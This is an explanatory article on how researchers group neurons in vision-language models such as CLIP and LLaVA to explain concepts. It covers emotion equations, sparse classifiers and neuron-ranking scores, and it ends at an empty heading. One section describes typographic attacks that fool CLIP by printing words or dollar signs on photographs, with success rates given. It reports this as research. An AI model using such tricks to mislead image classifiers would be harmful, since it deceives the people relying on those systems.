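# Grouping neurons in vision-language models to explain how they represent concepts

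## What a neuron group is

A vision-language model is a neural network that works on images and text together. Some score how well a caption fits a picture, while others take a picture and a question and write an answer. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into a new list, called the layer's activations. A neuron is one entry in that list. Researchers who try to explain these models want to know what each neuron represents.

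Sometimes a single neuron responds to a recognisable subject. OpenAI found a neuron in its widely used model CLIP that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Many concepts have no such neuron, so researchers pick out several neurons, called a neuron group, and claim that together they represent the concept. The best-known example is from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which describes the emotion "jealous" as a neuron for success plus a neuron for grumpiness.

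### Two kinds of model

CLIP is a contrastive model: it compares images with texts and never writes anything. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in space), and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. A matrix at the end of each encoder brings the two vectors to a common length. If u is the vector of image I and v the vector of text t, the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

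sim(I, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Training, not the formula itself, places a picture of a dog near the word "dog". Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each step adjusts the weights so that the real pairs get a higher cosine and all the wrong pairings (over a billion at that batch size) get a lower one. After training, anyone can make a classifier by writing sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the image's. This makes CLIP convenient for studying neuron groups, because every sentence defines a way to score images, and one can trace the score back to the neurons that raise it.

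A generative vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, LLaVA, built largely from existing parts. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors Z. A trained matrix W, the projector, converts these into vectors H = W · Z of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained W and the language model together. They left CLIP's image encoder unchanged throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this chain of encoder, projector and language model as the minimal template.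 Other models, such as Flamingo and BLIP-2, connect the encoder to the language model in more elaborate ways.

One way to see how the language model processes an image is the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an earlier layer and shows which word would score highest there. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) used it to trace the visual tokens covering a plate in an image. In the early layers the tokens decoded to nothing useful, but from the middle layers on they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". These readings depend only on the image, because a visual token has no access to the question that comes after it.

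*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had already found the same pattern in LLaVA's late layers. It also found that removing about 33 tokens on and around an object reduced the model's ability to identify the object more than removing 40 random tokens did. But in a different model, Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5% of visual tokens decoded to the correct object name even in the best layer. The object fills only part of most pictures, so one wouldn't expect a figure near 100%.

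### What the word "neuron" covers

"Neuron" means different things in different versions of CLIP. In the convolutional versions, the image network slides the same small filters across the whole picture. A neuron is one filter's output channel, with a value at every position. Goh and colleagues mostly studied the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized version. That layer has about 2,560 neurons, since 64 of them make up 2.5% of it.

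Other versions of CLIP, and the language models inside generative systems, are transformers. Their layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the hidden units between the two matrices. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) explains that neuron i, with activation zᵢ, adds zᵢ times its own fixed output vector to the running total from which the model finally predicts a word. An analyst can therefore describe a transformer neuron by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds.

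In the transformer version of CLIP, a neuron's effect on the output is hard to measure. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) note in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that the direct effect is negligible. A neuron instead influences the output through later attention layers, and they found that this indirect effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images per neuron. In generative models, the vector a neuron adds can directly affect the next word. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons that activate on particular image features and make related words more likely to come next, in a language model that was itself trained only on text.

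Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues record a neuron's value at the last token of the input, while Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, count how often a unit is positive across many tokens. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) extends the word "neuron" to rows and columns of the attention matrices. As a result, "the top 1% of neurons" in two papers may be selected from quite different sets of units.

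### How one learns what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. A second method, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an artificial image with an optimiser to maximise the neuron's activation, and the researcher then examines the resulting image. CLIP's image network also responds to writing, so a third method for CLIP is to render English words as images and record which ones activate the neuron.

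Goh and colleagues used all three tools and then chose labels by hand. These tools can miss part of what a neuron responds to. The most activating images leave out weaker responses, which can be informative. For example, CLIP's Donald Trump neuron also fires, less strongly, for Mike Pence. When a neuron responds to several distinct kinds of thing, an optimised image tends to be nonsensical or to show only some of them.

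Plenty of neurons do. Of 50 that Goh and colleagues sampled from CLIP's last convolutional layers, they judged 76% interpretable. A further 18% were polysemantic, meaning that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. An older image classifier, InceptionV1, has a neuron for cars and cat heads. One might suspect that headlights and cat eyes simply look alike, but feature visualisation produced a whole cat's head, whiskers included, and also the chrome and corners of a car, so the authors concluded that the neuron really does respond to both. Gandelsman and colleagues found a similar mix of ships and cars in CLIP's transformer version. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons of a scene-recognition network and called 31% of them polysemantic. (That figure isn't comparable with the 18%: the networks differ,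 and both numbers rest on people deciding by eye what counts as unrelated.)

A polysemantic neuron can't represent a concept alone, because its activation doesn't show which of its subjects is in the picture. Other concepts have no neuron of their own, including the vast majority of the people CLIP recognises. Some versions of CLIP have a neuron for the United Kingdom, while in others a Europe neuron seems to cover the country. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP could often identify San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, in their own photographs. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept didn't divide neatly into "California" and "city". Neurons can also be redundant. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that many CLIP neurons encode the same concept, so switching one off changes little.

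OpenAI guessed that information about San Francisco might lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates of a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero, and a small weighted group is the case in which only a few weights are nonzero. A network's concepts need not line up with single coordinates. Goh and colleagues had the impression that individual neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, which is some reason to start with neurons, though random directions are a weak baseline. Later methods learn directions from data, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a layer's activations using a few active units out of many.

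### Four things called a grouping

The literature uses the language of grouping for four different operations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A neuron group can be a family of neurons that are related only by having similar subjects. Goh and colleagues sorted CLIP's neurons by hand into families such as region neurons, emotion neurons and holiday neurons. The region family ranges from a neuron for the Northern Hemisphere to one for the US West Coast. The neurons in a family don't have to act together on any image, and no output of the model has to depend on the whole family.

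**A weighted sum that stands for a concept.** "Jealous" as success plus grumpiness belongs here. The most transparent version is a sparse linear model, a classifier fitted on a layer's activations under a penalty that leaves most weights at zero. For class c it computes

score(c) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the neurons' activations, the weights w and the constant b are specific to the class, and the surviving weights name the group. Goh and colleagues fitted one to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with about three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among the five best-scoring ones for 56.4% of images. That is poor for a classifier and startling for three neurons a class. It also means that a lot of what CLIP can tell apart is missing from these groups.

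**A logical formula can describe one neuron** by combining human concepts rather than neurons. Mu and Andreas describe unit 483 of their network as (water OR river) AND NOT blue. To score a candidate formula, they treat the neuron as "on" wherever its activation is in its top 0.5% and mark the pixels where the formula is true. The overlap is the area where both hold divided by the area where at least one does. A search then builds longer formulas out of the best short ones. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-term formula showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised the overlap to 0.17, which is better but still a loose fit. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can miss the best formula because it never tries most combinations.

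A neuron group can be **a set of neurons that a task depends on**. Wang and colleagues ranked all the feed-forward neurons in LLaVA's language model by their contribution to correct answers about pictures, then suppressed the top 1%. Accuracy fell by 27.3% in relative terms, compared with 0.85% when they suppressed randomly chosen neurons. The set contains thousands of neurons, which aren't weighted or combined by a formula. It doesn't obviously represent a concept, because the neurons specific to question answering mainly strengthened generic candidate answers.

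Zhao and colleagues' groups correspond more closely to concepts, because each contains neurons that fire more often for one emotion than for any other. Gemma-4-12B recognised emotions in faces with 60.5% accuracy. Switching off the neurons for one emotion lowered accuracy on faces showing that emotion to 34.7% on average and slightly raised accuracy on the others. Switching off random sets of the same size left accuracy at 60.2%. This shows that the model needs these neurons to pick "anger" from a list of options, but it does not establish that they represent anger.

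### Did the model form the group, or did the analyst?

A neuron group usually reflects both the model's structure and the analysts' choices. The region family is largely the analysts' work. Goh and colleagues put its share of CLIP's neurons at about 4% on a conservative definition and perhaps 8% on a liberal one, so the family's size can double without any change in the network. The sum for "jealous" comes more from the model, since it starts from weights that CLIP itself applies when it compares an image with a sentence. But Goh and colleagues then shortened the list with a sparse regression and removed more neurons by hand.

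When formulas describe neurons, the analyst supplies the vocabulary. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best description was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images show that it responds to vertical rails. Their dataset had no label for these, so the formula combined three other labels, which made the neuron look polysemantic.

The ranking method determines which neurons go into a task set, though these sets look more objective because the damage from suppressing them can be measured. Wang and colleagues compared their ranking with three others on the same question-answering task in LLaVA, using each to select 1% of the neurons. Suppressing the sets chosen by the other three reduced accuracy by 3.2%, 6.8% and 11.3%, compared with 27.3% for their own. The four sets can't all contain the same neurons, yet a researcher with only one of the rankings could have presented its top 1% as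 the neurons LLaVA uses to answer questions about pictures.

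## How the emotion and ImageNet groups in CLIP were built

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* groups neurons in three ways. Goh and colleagues sorted neurons into families by eye, fitted a classifier to labelled photographs to get the ImageNet groups, and derived the emotion groups from sentences. The equation "jealous = success + grumpy" was therefore derived without any photographs of jealous people.

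### Labels and families

All three procedures depend on the neurons' labels, because a list of unlabelled neurons explains nothing to a reader. Goh and colleagues looked at hundreds of images and words that activated the neurons before choosing labels, then grouped a selection of labelled neurons from four versions of CLIP into families. They estimated that 76% of neurons are interpretable from a sample of only 50, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 88%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for their judgement of what counts as interpretable.

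The emotion family has dozens of members. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". A surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to faces, even when most of the face is hidden. The family is defined broadly enough to include a "creative" neuron that responds to art studios, partly because some emotion wheels (charts of feeling words) include "creative". Other neurons mainly respond to something else but also help represent an emotion. A jail neuron helps represent "persecuted", and a question mark neuron helps represent "curious".

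To see the different kinds of image that activate a neuron, the authors developed a variant of feature visualisation. The ordinary method searches for the image x that maximises the neuron's activation f(g(x)), where g(x) is the list of activations in a lower layer and f is the rest of the computation up to the neuron. The variant adds a term for a theme, such as faces:

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

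The weights w come from a linear classifier that uses lower-layer activations to distinguish pictures of faces from ordinary pictures. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each of those activations affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An image therefore scores well if it activates the neuron through face-like features. The resulting faces smile, cry or stare wide-eyed depending on the neuron. The expression is useful evidence for a label, but the presence of a face is not, because the researcher chose to generate faces.

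The team studied three neurons more closely: the Donald Trump neuron, an East Africa neuron and one it calls "mental illness". For each, the team collected images across the whole range of activations, from strong inhibition to strong firing, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled more than 1,500 images. Over 90% of the images that drove the Trump neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The East Africa neuron fired most strongly for flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed this.

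The paper notes that even these graphs show only how often a strong activation means the category is present, not how many images of a rare category fail to activate the neuron. The paper has no graphs for the neurons labelled "success" and "grumpy", so their names are based on the quicker tools.

### Three neurons per ImageNet class

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of words that places each class under broader ones. A Labrador retriever is a canine, a canine is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Classifiers are normally trained without this structure, on 1,000 unrelated labels. Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse linear model to those labels, following the method of Radford and colleagues, and examined which neurons kept nonzero weights.

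At about three neurons per class, the whole classifier has around 3,000 nonzero weights. If its inputs were the roughly 2,560 neurons of the last convolutional layer, a classifier without the penalty would have more than two and a half million. The small one works at all because related classes share neurons:

- A bird neuron gives evidence for bald eagle, kite, magpie, albatross, dunlin, oystercatcher, American robin, jay and stork.
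- A dog neuron gives evidence for Siberian husky, miniature pinscher, papillon, cocker spaniel and border collie.
- A string neuron gives evidence for acoustic guitar, electric guitar, violin, cello, banjo and plectrum.
- An underwater neuron supports a cluster of water-related classes.

A plectrum isn't a string instrument, and the water classes don't form a branch of WordNet. Both cases fit the paper's general view that each of these neurons responds to a topic and whatever goes with it, much as words from one topic lie close together in a language model.

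The bird neuron is evidence for both magpie and jay, so the one or two other neurons in each group have to tell the two birds apart. The 56.4% accuracy figure is also based on five guesses per picture, which helps a lot once the classifier has narrowed the options to birds.

Goh and colleagues describe the result as a taxonomy that very roughly mimics ImageNet's own. They stress that CLIP never received that hierarchy as a training signal, and suggest that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems. Their evidence does not fully support this suggestion. CLIP did form a general bird neuron without being trained to, but the links from that neuron to nine bird classes come from the classifier, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. Any classifier limited to three neurons per class would use a bird neuron for several bird classes if it had one, because a single weight on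 that neuron rules out most other classes. They also give examples but do not measure the fit, for instance by testing whether classes that are close together in WordNet share more neurons than distant ones.

They see a hint of the same structure in the region neurons, which range from the whole world through the northern hemisphere and the United States to the West Coast. But these neurons don't behave like a tree of categories such as WordNet, where every Labrador is also a canine. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't fire for the names of American cities, and a more specific neuron, like the West Coast one, fires instead. The Europe neuron, however, does fire for the names of European cities.

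### From a sentence to a weight for every neuron

CLIP's image network has far fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, but CLIP can still match pictures with the rarer words. To find out how, Goh and colleagues estimated how much each image neuron contributes to the match between a picture and a sentence such as "I feel jealous".

The calculation starts from the last step of the image network. At that point every position p in the picture has its own list of neuron activations, xₚ. An attention layer merges the positions into one vector for the whole image:

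y = W_o W_v (A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … )

W_o and W_v are fixed matrices that CLIP learned in training. The attention weights A₁, A₂ and so on add up to one, and they depend on the picture, which makes the step nonlinear. Suppose, however, that all positions have the same activations x. Then it makes no difference how the attention weights divide up, and the sum is just x. Apart from constant terms, the image vector becomes a fixed matrix times x, and its match with a text vector v takes a simple form:

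score(x, v) ≈ xᵀ W v / (‖x‖ ‖v‖)

The matrix W contains the fixed weights between the neurons and the final comparison. The numerator of this fraction is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of x and v when the other is held fixed.

Now fix the sentence. The product a = W v is a list with one number per image neuron, and the top of the fraction is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each aᵢ is the amount that one more unit of activation in neuron i adds to this sum. The list a is the sentence's attribution vector. It plays the same role as the weights in the ImageNet classifier, but it isn't fitted to labelled pictures. CLIP's text encoder and the trained matrix W produce a new list for each sentence. OpenAI's announcement stated the underlying observation more loosely, describing the concepts in these neurons as "almost linear".

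*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls its approximation "somewhat extreme". The attention weights matter because activations can vary greatly across an image, as between the face and the wall in a photograph of a person against a wall. The paper defends the formula partly by pointing to similar structure in other contrastive models and in transformers.

One can also use the formula in reverse, by fixing a neuron and searching for the text that matches it best. The authors did this with hill climbing, which repeatedly changes the text and keeps the changes that raise the score. The resulting texts are mostly gibberish, but they contain words related to the neurons' labels. One text for the "shocked" neuron begins with "omg!", the texts for the "sleepy" neuron include "in a deep sleep", and the search for the "incarcerated" neuron produced "mason correctional corrections".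 This is reasonable support for the labels, because the texts come from the text encoder, while the labels came from the images and rendered words that activate each neuron. However, the authors say they cherry-picked the texts they show from a set of 28.

### From the weights to an equation

An attribution vector has an entry for every neuron, which is too many to read. Reducing it to "success + grumpy" required a list of emotion words, three sentence templates, a regression and some cleaning by hand.

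The word list goes back to the feeling wheel, a chart that the psychologist Gloria Willcox published in 1982 to help people name what they feel. A worksheet that reproduces the chart, *The Feeling Wheel* (Willcox, 2023), arranges 72 feelings in six groups: sad, mad, scared, joyful, powerful and peaceful. The worksheet includes "jealous", "bored", "intimate" and "confident", but not "interested", "inquisitive", "accepted", "pressured", "stressed" or "let down", although Goh and colleagues report neurons for all six of these missing words.

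They probably used a later version of the wheel. According to Wong (2019), in *Feelings Wheel*, Willcox's wheel apparently led to a 2014 version by Kaitlin Robbs and then to a 2015 version by Geoffrey Roberts. A list based on Robbs's version, *Emotion word wheel*, contains "interested", "inquisitive" and "accepted".

Which wheel was used matters somewhat, because the makers of these charts weren't trying to sample emotions evenly. Roberts works with people who have a limited emotional vocabulary, and FlowingData's *Wheel of emotional words* (2020) quotes him as calling his list "heavily focused on negative emotions". Wong objected that several of Roberts's words don't name feelings. Someone who feels "disrespected" is making a claim about another person, and might feel angry, sad or even delighted about it. One could say much the same of "accepted", "pressured" and "let down".

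Goh and colleagues put each word into the templates "i am feeling {emotion}", "Me feeling {emotion} on my face" and "a photo of me with a {emotion} expression on my face", which gave three attribution vectors labeled with that word. They then fitted a sparse logistic regression to predict the label from the vector. Like the ImageNet classifier, it scores each label with a weighted sum that has few nonzero weights, and the label with the highest score is the most probable. The neurons with nonzero weights for a word form its group. Roughly, a positive weight means that sentences with the word draw on the neuron more than sentences with the other words do, and a negative weight means that they draw on it less.

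The inputs to the regression are the attributions a, which come from sentences, rather than the activations x, which come from pictures. The regression selects neurons that help separate the words from one another, so the group for "jealous" contains neurons that distinguish "jealous" from the other words on the wheel. These need not be the neurons that contribute most to the match with "jealous". For example, two of the three templates mention a face, so a neuron for faces might raise the match with every sentence on the list and still appear in no equation.

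If the list had 72 words, the regression had 216 sentence vectors to learn from, each with a couple of thousand entries, one per neuron. When neurons outnumber sentences by that much, many different small groups of neurons can usually separate the words equally well, and the penalty determines which one the regression selects. The paper doesn't report how strong the penalty was. The accompanying code, OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021), reproduces "some of the diagrams" by its own description.

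Finally, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" removed neurons that respond to bigrams, meaning pairs of neighbouring letters or words. CLIP's image network has several typographic neurons, such as one for the ending "-ing", and the paper suggests that these may help it represent writing it can't fully read. Removing them makes an explanation of jealousy easier to follow, but it could also leave out part of how CLIP scores the sentence "I feel jealous". CLIP learned from internet images, many of which contain writing, and a picture of the printed word "jealous" matches that sentence very well, so a neuron for some of the word's letters would contribute to the score. The paper says the vectors were cleaned "for the purposes of this article" and doesn't list which neurons were removed.

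"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also excludes some neurons in a different experiment, which renders words as images and records the activations. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen" in some cases, provided the typographic neurons are masked first. So the arithmetic holds for the part of the layer that deals with meaning, once a person has chosen which neurons belong to that part.

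### The equations

Besides "jealous", Goh and colleagues spell out these:

- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- interested = question mark + heart
- inquisitive = question mark + shocked
- surprised = celebration + shock

For other words, the paper names only some of the neurons. The group for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, the one for "creative" a painting neuron, and the one for "let down" a neuron for destruction. The group for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, which the paper attributes to the text encoder associating that period with embarrassment. The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". This is consistent with the labelled images, since those that activate the neuron most strongly all relate to low states of mind, and those that activate it less strongly relate to ordinary sadness.

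OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, interprets two equations. It takes "surprised" to mean a particular kind of shock, perhaps one mixed with delight or wonder. It calls the equation for "intimate" reductive, because subtracting illness rules out an intimate moment with a sick loved one. This is a fair comment on the weights, but a negative weight in this regression only means that "intimate" draws less on the sick neuron than the other words on the list do. If that list leans towards unpleasant feelings, quite a few pleasant words could have a negative weight for "sick".

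The equations sound like psychology, and the authors mention a possible link with the idea that complex emotions combine basic ones. The sum for "jealous" includes grumpiness and success but doesn't include whose success it is, so readers have to fill in, as they easily can, that someone is grumpy about another person's success.

It is also unknown whether the success and grumpiness neurons fire when CLIP is given a picture of a jealous person. The equations come from text weights, and the paper reports no test on pictures of people showing the emotions in question. It warns, too, that the neurons respond to cues such as facial expressions, which don't reliably show what a person feels. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023), a later study of a different model, did test its chosen neurons on images. Its supplement acknowledges that a selection method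 might merely pick neurons that are highly active on everything. The study therefore sampled 200 images from each of ten ImageNet classes and checked whether the chosen neurons were more active on images of their own concept than on others.

Some equations contain undesirable associations. The equation for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues conclude that CLIP probably uses such spurious correlations when it matches captions to emotional expressions. Within the approximation, more activity in the overweight neuron favours "confident" over other words on the list. The paper doesn't measure how often this changes CLIP's choice for a real photograph, which also depends on everything else in the picture.

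The researchers had evidence from the image side for a different association, between Muslims and terrorism. They rendered words as images, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. The resulting vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine of 0.52 with the vector for "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't itself contain "terror". OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. Together, these findings make it hard to dismiss the association as an accident of one method. "Confident" and "pressured" have no second line of evidence.

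### An atlas of emotion words

Goh and colleagues also looked at all the attribution vectors together. They stacked them into a table M, with one row per vector and one column per neuron, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation. This method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes close to the original:

M ≈ H F

Each of the k rows of F is a pattern over neurons, called a factor, and each row of H gives the amounts of the k factors that make up one vector. The researcher chooses k. (Attributions can be negative, and the paper doesn't explain how the authors handled those entries.)

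With two factors, the result roughly matched valence and arousal, the axes psychologists often use for how pleasant and how intense a mood is. With seven, it nearly reproduced a familiar division into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, but with a category related to affection in place of "disgusted". That category included "valued" and "loving" but also "lonely" and "insignificant".

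The seven categories are the core emotions of some modern wheels, such as Just One Norfolk's *Emotion Wheel*, a chart for parents to use with children. Willcox's own wheel has a different set of six groups. So the comparison matches the factors against a later chart, at the value of k that suits that chart. If the words came from a similar wheel, the analysis recovered a good part of the arrangement a person had already given them.

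That is still a real finding, since the attribution vectors contain no information about where a word sat on the wheel, but it may not have much to do with image neurons. An attribution vector is the text vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and the text vectors for "lonely" and "isolated" may well be close together before the multiplication. Much of the atlas could therefore reflect what the text encoder learned about English. Running the same factorisation on the text vectors alone would help settle this, though they also contain negative numbers.

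### Raising one neuron on a blank image

The bilinear formula is only approximate, so Goh and colleagues checked it against the real network. For each equation they show, they ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the last-layer activation of the top neuron in the attribution vector, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word went up.

The formula got the direction of the effect right for these neurons, although the real network's attention layer and its division by the vectors' lengths could have made the prediction wrong. But a blank image is an easier test than a crowded photograph, because its positions are nearly alike, which is close to the condition under which the formula holds.

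The test also raises only one neuron at a time. If the success neuron is the top neuron for "jealous", the test shows that raising it improves the match with "jealous". Raising it might improve the match with "proud" even more, but the paper doesn't report the effect on other words. The test leaves out the grumpiness neuron, so the result would have been the same if the regression had paired success with something irrelevant. To test the pair, one would raise both neurons together, check whether "jealous" gains more than the other words on the list, and repeat this with random pairs.

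### Writing on photographs

The other test started from what a neuron responds to. CLIP has a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks, strings of dollar signs, and words like "price" and "cheap". If the neuron helps CLIP recognise piggy banks, writing dollar signs on an unrelated photograph should make CLIP more likely to classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI showed this effect with a picture of a dog.

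To measure how often typographic attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a text in the same style at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as successful if its target class became the most probable and hadn't been before the text was added. They found attacks by looking through the neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular writing, and separately by a brute-force search through short ImageNet class names.

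| Target class | Text on the photograph | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the authors found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% | Looking through neurons |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% | Looking through neurons |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% | Looking through neurons |

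The 36.4% for piggy banks is the lowest figure here, but it is still very high for one class among a thousand. Without any writing, the classifier got 74.2% of the photographs right, so it can't have been the model with three neurons per class, which got only 56.4% right even with five guesses per photograph. The attack therefore works on a classifier that uses many more neurons per class than the one that supplied the small ImageNet groups.

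This is better evidence than the blank-image check in one respect, because the researchers used a neuron's responses to predict how CLIP would classify altered photographs, and the prediction could have failed. But it concerned only one neuron, and it succeeded partly because CLIP can read. The attacks that use class names required no knowledge of neurons. In one, printing "pizza" eight times on a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and cut that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. When colour words were printed in the wrong colour, CLIP made a great many errors in classifying them by the colour of the print.

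Dollar signs aren't the name of the class, so the "piggy bank" prediction must depend on some link between money and the object. The finance neuron (neuron 1330) is an obvious candidate for that link, though other neurons might carry it too. The paper doesn't report repeating the attack with neuron 1330 switched off, which would have shown how much of the 36.4% depends on it.

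## Choosing which neurons go into a group

Goh and colleagues could look through the few thousand neurons of one CLIP layer and notice that one of them responds to money. The language model in a generative system has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons, so researchers score each neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones. They use at least half a dozen such scores, which often select different neurons.

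### Scores based on when a neuron fires

The simplest score is how often a neuron is active. Suppose the inputs fall into categories, such as emotions. The firing rate of neuron i in category c is

P(i, c) = (tokens in category c on which neuron i is positive) / (all tokens in category c)

Ranking neurons by firing rate tends to select those that are active on almost every input. Ranking by average activation size has much the same problem. Wang and colleagues add that a strongly active neuron may make the right answer less likely, or may write information that later attention layers filter out.

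Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread over the categories. Divide each P(i, c) by the neuron's total over all categories, which gives shares q(c) that add up to one. Then

H(i) = −Σ q(c) log q(c)

H is zero if the neuron fires for only one category and highest if it fires equally for all categories. Low entropy therefore indicates a selective neuron, but a neuron that fires on only two tokens in the whole dataset also has zero entropy if both tokens come from the same category. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to particular cultures. Before using entropy, they discarded every neuron whose highest firing rate fell below the 95th percentile of all the rates. They needed another rule to assign neurons to cultures, because H gives one number per neuron rather than one per category.

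A third score measures how far a neuron's firing rate in one category is from its average over all categories:

D(i, c) = |P(i, c) − average of P(i, ·)|

Because of the absolute value, D also selects neurons that fire unusually rarely for the category. Some neurons also have very uneven firing rates in general. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative vision-language model, the standard deviation of the firing rate across cultures was larger than its mean for 12.27% of neurons. Zhao and colleagues worried that a large D might reflect this unevenness and not a preference for one culture, so they proposed the contrastive activation margin, or ConAct:

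M(i, c) = P(i, c) − (neuron i's second-highest rate), if c is the category with its highest rate

The neuron is ineligible for every other category. According to the paper's abstract, ConAct identified culture-sensitive neurons better than frequency and entropy did in tests on three vision-language models.

A drawback of ConAct for studying how concepts combine is that it assigns each neuron to at most one category and gives a low score to a neuron that two categories share. For example, CLIP's grumpiness neuron appears in the equations for both "jealous" and "bored", but ConAct could assign it to only one of them.

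### An example with four neurons

Suppose a model has only four neurons and an analyst wants to find the one for anger. The firing rates in this table are invented, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Neuron | Anger | Sadness | Joy | Entropy H | Difference D for anger | Margin M for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
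| C | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Frequency selects neuron A, entropy selects neuron D, the difference from the mean selects neuron B, and the margin selects neuron C. Few people would choose A, which is active on everything, or D, which is hardly ever active. An activity filter would remove D, and entropy would then select B. Choosing between B and C is harder, because B fires on more of the angry inputs but C is better at telling anger from sadness.

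If the analyst wants two neurons instead of one, the difference from the mean and the margin both select B and C. Their selections differ again for joy. The difference from the mean ranks B first, with 0.35, because B almost never fires for joy. ConAct finds no neuron for joy.

### Scores that take the output into account

Firing rates don't show how a neuron affects the model's answer. Neuron C might fire on angry inputs but have no influence on whether the model answers "anger".

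The weights of a sparse linear model are a partial remedy. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, describe a family of classifiers that predict a concept from the activations by minimising

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ²

and then rank neurons by the size of their weights. If λ₂ is zero, this is the lasso, whose penalty sets most weights to zero. If λ₁ is zero, it is ridge regression, which makes weights small but rarely zero. A large weight shows that the neuron is useful to this classifier, but the model itself might not use the neuron for anything related to the concept. The size of a weight also depends on the neuron's scale, since a neuron with activations ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect.

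Gradient attribution uses the model's own output. Let s be the model's score for an answer and xᵢ the neuron's activation. A common version is

Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

In a linear formula, such as the sum aᵢxᵢ that approximates CLIP's match with a sentence, this is exactly the neuron's contribution. In a nonlinear network, the gradient is reliable only for small changes. If s is a probability already close to 1, the gradient may be close to zero even for a neuron that the answer depends on.

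The direct approach is to switch the neuron off and measure how much s falls. This is slow because it takes a separate run of the model for each neuron, and it underestimates the importance of any neuron that others can compensate for. A faster estimate multiplies the neuron's activation by the match between its output vector and the vector for the answer. This takes a single run but leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers.

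### How HONES ranks neurons

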